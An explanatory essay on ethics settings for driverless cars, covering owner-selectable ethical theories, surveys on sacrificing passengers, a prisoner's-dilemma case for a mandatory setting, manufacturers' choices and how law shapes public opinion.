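Few owners could say whether they value their own lives at 0.6 or 0.7. *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) proposes that owners instead pick an ethical theory from a menu on the car's screen. Each theory puts the same eight concerns in a different order. The table gives each theory's top three concerns and what the car would do in the tunnel problem if it applied the whole list strictly in order.

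| Setting | First | Second | Third | Tunnel problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Harm the fewest people | Least damage to people | Passengers and outsiders equally | Tie among people |
| Distributive justice | Least damage to people | Harm the fewest people | Passengers and outsiders equally | Tie among people |
| Deontology | Outsiders, and children or incapacitated passengers | Harm the fewest people | Least damage to people | Wall |
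| Kantian | Outsiders | Harm the fewest people | Passengers | Wall |
| Altruism | Outsiders | Passengers | Harm the fewest people | Wall |
| Ethical egoism | Passengers | Outsiders | Harm the fewest people | Child |

The deontological setting protects children on board because, unlike healthy adults, they have not knowingly accepted the risk of the journey. Animals and objects come last on every list, which has an absurd result in the two ties. A utilitarian car that followed its list to the last concern, avoiding objects, would run over the child to spare the tunnel wall. Strict order also causes trouble for the altruistic car, which puts sparing outsiders above limiting the damage and so could kill its passenger to save a pedestrian from a bruise.

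Millan Blanquel and colleagues placed the menu within legal limits. They allowed the egoistic setting only when there were as many people outside the car as inside, because they thought nobody may value one life above two or more. This rule removes the worst choices on the knob, but also much of the owner's freedom. If two children had fallen in front of the tunnel, an owner travelling alone could no longer tell the car to protect her.

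### What people approve of and what they would buy

If owners could choose, many would apparently protect themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys conducted in the second half of 2015, with 1,928 American participants in total, according to Science News.

| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
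| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% said yes |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative? | Median 19 out of 100 |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy one that protects its passengers? | Median 50 out of 100 |
| 376 | Should the law require a car to sacrifice its passenger to save ten people? | Average about 40 out of 100 |
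| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car that the law requires to minimise casualties? | Median 21 out of 100 |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy one without such a law? | Median 59 out of 100 |

In the remaining survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to benefit from other people's sacrifices without making the same sacrifice.

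The gap between approving and buying is too large to be explained by sampling error, but it may be smaller among real buyers. Participants were paid 25 cents each, were not buying a car, and had just imagined dying in one, sometimes with a family member. Someone choosing a car would more likely think about price and crashes in general. Krügel and Uhl found people more generous when the sacrifice was a small added risk rather than certain death. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that they had measured opinion on a public issue that had only just emerged.

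### A mandatory setting and the prisoner's dilemma

Gogoll and Müller concluded that the government should choose one setting for everybody. They argued that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, all are worse off than if they had cooperated. According to Bracanović's summary of the argument in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, even people willing to sacrifice themselves would notice that selfish owners were taking advantage of them and would eventually switch to selfish settings.

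Suppose that Anna and Ben live in the same village and each owns a driverless car. Each year there is a 50 in a million chance that Anna's car must either hit a wall, with a 20 per cent chance of killing her, or hit Ben on foot, with a 60 per cent chance of killing him. The chance that Ben's car faces the same choice about Anna is also 50 in a million. Their yearly risks of death, per million, are:

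| | Ben's car minimises harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car minimises harm** | Anna 10, Ben 10 | Anna 40, Ben 0 |
| **Anna's car protects Anna** | Anna 0, Ben 40 | Anna 30, Ben 30 |

Whatever Ben chooses, Anna cuts her own risk by 10 if her car protects her, and the same is true for Ben. But if both cars protect their owners, each owner faces a risk of 30, compared with 10 if both cars minimise harm. A law requiring both cars to minimise harm would therefore leave both owners safer.

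This result requires Anna and Ben to be selfish. If Anna counted Ben's death as more than a third as bad as her own, she would choose to minimise harm even if Ben did not, because she would be accepting a risk of 10 to spare him a risk of 30. On the knob, that means any setting below 0.75, so someone could favour herself quite strongly without causing the problem. Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys suggest that many buyers would favour themselves even more strongly, but the participants never set a weight, so nobody knows how many would.

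The argument also requires both owners to walk as well as drive. Anna gains from the law only if Ben's car endangers her at least a third as often as her car endangers him. If she drives everywhere and Ben has no car, the law raises her risk from 0 to 10 and lowers his from 30 to 0. Saving more lives is a good reason to pass the law, but it makes Anna less safe in order to protect Ben, and Gogoll and Müller wanted to show that the rule is in everyone's interest.

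The table also leaves out a practical difficulty: a mandatory setting might put people off buying the cars. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars would prevent 90 per cent of them, in line with the most optimistic estimate of prevented accidents that Bonnefon and colleagues cite. Suppose also that a mandatory setting would save another 50 people a year. If the law put buyers off and delayed the switch by one year, 9,000 more people would die, and the setting would take 180 years to save that many. Similarly, the psychologist Kurt Gray told Science News that accidents would fall even if every driverless car protected its passengers, because the cars would not speed, drive drunk or text.

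### When the manufacturer chooses

If there is no knob or law, the manufacturer chooses whom the car protects. Contissa and colleagues expected market pressure to push carmakers towards protecting passengers, who, unlike pedestrians, buy or hire the cars.

In October 2016 the magazine *Car and Driver* reported that a Mercedes-Benz manager had said the company's future driverless cars would protect their occupants first. Huang quotes him in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* as saying that if you know you can save at least one person, you should "save the one in the car", and that the first priority is to prevent a death you are sure you can prevent. Huang suggests that the manager may have meant only that a certain rescue comes before an uncertain one. On 18 October Daimler, the parent company, issued a correction that denied any favouritism and stated in its headline that neither programmers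 nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

The correction doesn't fully answer the worry. A car usually has more information about its passenger than about people outside, so a rule of choosing a certain rescue over an uncertain one will favour the passenger without assigning a value to any life. If the car could either save its one passenger for certain or swerve and have an 80 per cent chance of saving each of three pedestrians, it would save the passenger under this rule, even though swerving would save 2.4 people on average.

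Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that carmakers owe other road users more than this. Firms should aim to reduce total harm and, within that aim, spread the risks of the road equally unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. In one of his cases, a bus with a driver and 30 passengers has swerved into the path of a driverless car on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90 per cent chance that the bus will go over the edge, killing all 31 people in it. If the car drives into the rock face instead, its only occupant has a 10 per cent chance of dying. Staying in the lane therefore leads to about 28 expected deaths, compared with 0.1 for hitting the rock face. Under Contissa and colleagues' formula, the car would stay in its lane only if the occupant valued her own life at almost 280 times each of theirs.

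Berkey's main concern is that cars that favour their occupants would move risk from rich people to people who can't afford a driverless car, since these cars will probably be expensive at first. If everyone could afford them, he would let the cars favour their occupants to some extent, because people who still chose to drive themselves would be imposing an avoidable danger. He suggests greater protection for pedestrians, since they impose hardly any risk on others.

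Carmakers could reply that they already sell large SUVs, which protect the people inside and endanger those in smaller cars. Berkey accepts the comparison but finds the SUVs troubling too. Carmakers could also point out that a driverless car that favors its owner may still be safer for everyone than a human driver. Suppose it cuts the risk from 100 to 20 for its owner and from 100 to 80 for other people, while a fairer design would cut both to 40. Berkey would prefer the car that favors its owner to no driverless car, but he doubts those are the only options, because firms could explain to buyers how safe the fairer design is.

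Berkey concludes that every firm has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. Once one firm has done so, it is probably permissible for others to follow, because customers would otherwise go to the firm that offers the protection. This makes the duty easy to escape, since one firm's breach releases all the others and each firm has a motive to claim that a rival moved first. The second firm's cars also put people at risk, and the fact that another firm would have sold such cars is a weak justification to offer the people they hit. Berkey himself thinks the law should ideally forbid such programming.

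### Objections to private rankings

Pedestrians have not agreed to the setting of the car that hits them. Bracanović argues in Kant's terms that an owner who sacrifices others to save herself uses them merely as means. But saving the owner usually doesn't depend on the pedestrian being there, just as Foot's tram driver doesn't need the one man on the track in order to save the five. The lack of consent is a better objection. A defender of user choice can answer that nobody consents to the reflexes of human drivers either, and that the law may already excuse a driver who saves herself at a pedestrian's expense. On this view, the knob only lets owners make in advance a choice that drivers have always had. But an owner setting the knob, like a programmer, has time to think, which makes her harder to excuse than a frightened driver.

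The consent objection also applies to the altruistic setting, because an owner may offer her own life but not that of a friend in the back seat or a child who can't agree.

The chooser also benefits from her choice. People don't usually let a judge try her own case, or one patient allocate the only organ. The best reply is that ordinary morality allows people to care more about themselves than about strangers. Even Thomson, who came to think that a bystander may not turn the trolley onto someone else, didn't think the bystander must die to save the five. That supports an owner whose car won't drive into a wall to save strangers more than one whose car mounts the pavement and hits someone to save her. Insurance could make selfish owners pay, as Contissa and colleagues suggest, but probably not much. If selfish settings caused one extra death a year for every 100 million cars, a premium based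 on the American value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, would be 14 cents per car per year.

A third complaint is that a parameter in a car's software can affect everyone who encounters any of the million cars running it, whereas one driver's selfishness affects only the people she meets. Vanderelst and Winfield turned their robot from a helper into a cheat by changing a single line of code. User choice looks better here than a setting fixed by the manufacturer, because a million owners will not all choose the same setting. But many people never change a default. If 95 per cent of owners kept the factory setting, 950,000 cars in every million would follow the manufacturer's choice, even though the choice was nominally the owners'. A designer could avoid this by making each owner choose before the first trip, though some would tap whichever option appeared first.

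A final objection is that a knob lets the owner and the manufacturer blame each other. The owner can say that the car chose the victim, and the manufacturer can say that the owner chose the setting. Contissa and colleagues think that responsibility for the choice would pass from the manufacturer to the user. If the car records each change of setting, a court can see who chose it. Millan Blanquel and colleagues add that choosing a setting is not premeditation, since the owner neither plans nor expects a crash, and that the owner should face civil rather than criminal liability. This reply is convincing for a privately owned car with one user, but less so for a taxi or a hired car, where the person at risk may not know who last changed the setting.

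### A public rule, and how the law changes opinion

A regulator has no personal stake in protecting the car's passengers and can listen to pedestrians as well as owners. Germany already forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics, and the EU forbids giving people outside the car lower priority than its passengers, which seems to rule out the half of the knob's range that favors passengers. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) examines how much the German act of 2021 leaves unregulated.

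Bracanović also objects to public settings. He argues that if the state chooses, it takes a moral decision away from people when it matters most. He thinks a vote wouldn't help because majorities can be wrong, as everyone on the losing side of a dispute about abortion or capital punishment believes. But owners can be wrong too, and the people they endanger can't vote them out. Bracanović would give cars no rule for choosing one life over another. But a car without such a rule still brakes, steers or carries on, so its ordinary driving software would determine who gets hit without anyone having considered the question.

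Public deliberation could supply reasons that a quick online survey doesn't collect, provided that it includes people who walk, cycle or can't afford a car. The organisers would also have to consider what participants already know about the law. Huang, a law professor at Columbia University, gave 952 American adults a story about a driverless car that swerves to avoid a falling tree and heads towards two cyclists. The car can seriously injure both cyclists, or swerve again into a ditch and seriously injure its passenger, who owns it. In every version, it swerves into the ditch. Huang randomly assigned participants to read that the law required the car to protect its passengers, that it required the car to minimise casualties without favouring its passengers, or that it didn't specify either.

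| What the law said | Sacrifice morally prohibited | Permissible | Morally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Nothing | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

One sentence about an imaginary law changed, by about 14 percentage points, the share of participants who thought the sacrifice was morally required. Huang warns of a feedback loop in which lawmakers adopt a rule, the rule makes people approve of it, and a later survey seems to show that the lawmakers were right. Participants also had to answer a question about the law first, so some may have guessed that the researcher wanted them to agree with it.

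The law didn't reverse opinion, though. Even among people who read that the car had to protect its passengers, nearly twice as many said the sacrifice was required as said it was prohibited. The effect could also help a regulator worried about the reluctant buyers Bonnefon and colleagues described, since people might oppose an impartial setting less once it was law. But Huang asked only for moral judgements, and people may approve of a sacrifice without buying the car that would make it.

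Huang also asked the 106 people who thought the sacrifice was prohibited to say who was morally responsible for it, and they could name more than one party. Two thirds named the company that made Charlie, 43 per cent the lawmakers, 32 per cent the owner and 11 per cent Charlie itself. The owner in the story had no knob, and more people might have named her if she had chosen the setting. But many people would probably still blame a company that tried to shift moral responsibility to its customers.

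A regulator could limit the owner's choice without abolishing it, by allowing knob settings from impartial to altruistic and blocking those that favour the passenger. Millar's old woman, when travelling alone, could then still choose to have the car hit the wall rather than the child. An owner could not choose to have the car kill the child to save her, because the child would be the one harmed and the choice is therefore not the owner's alone.
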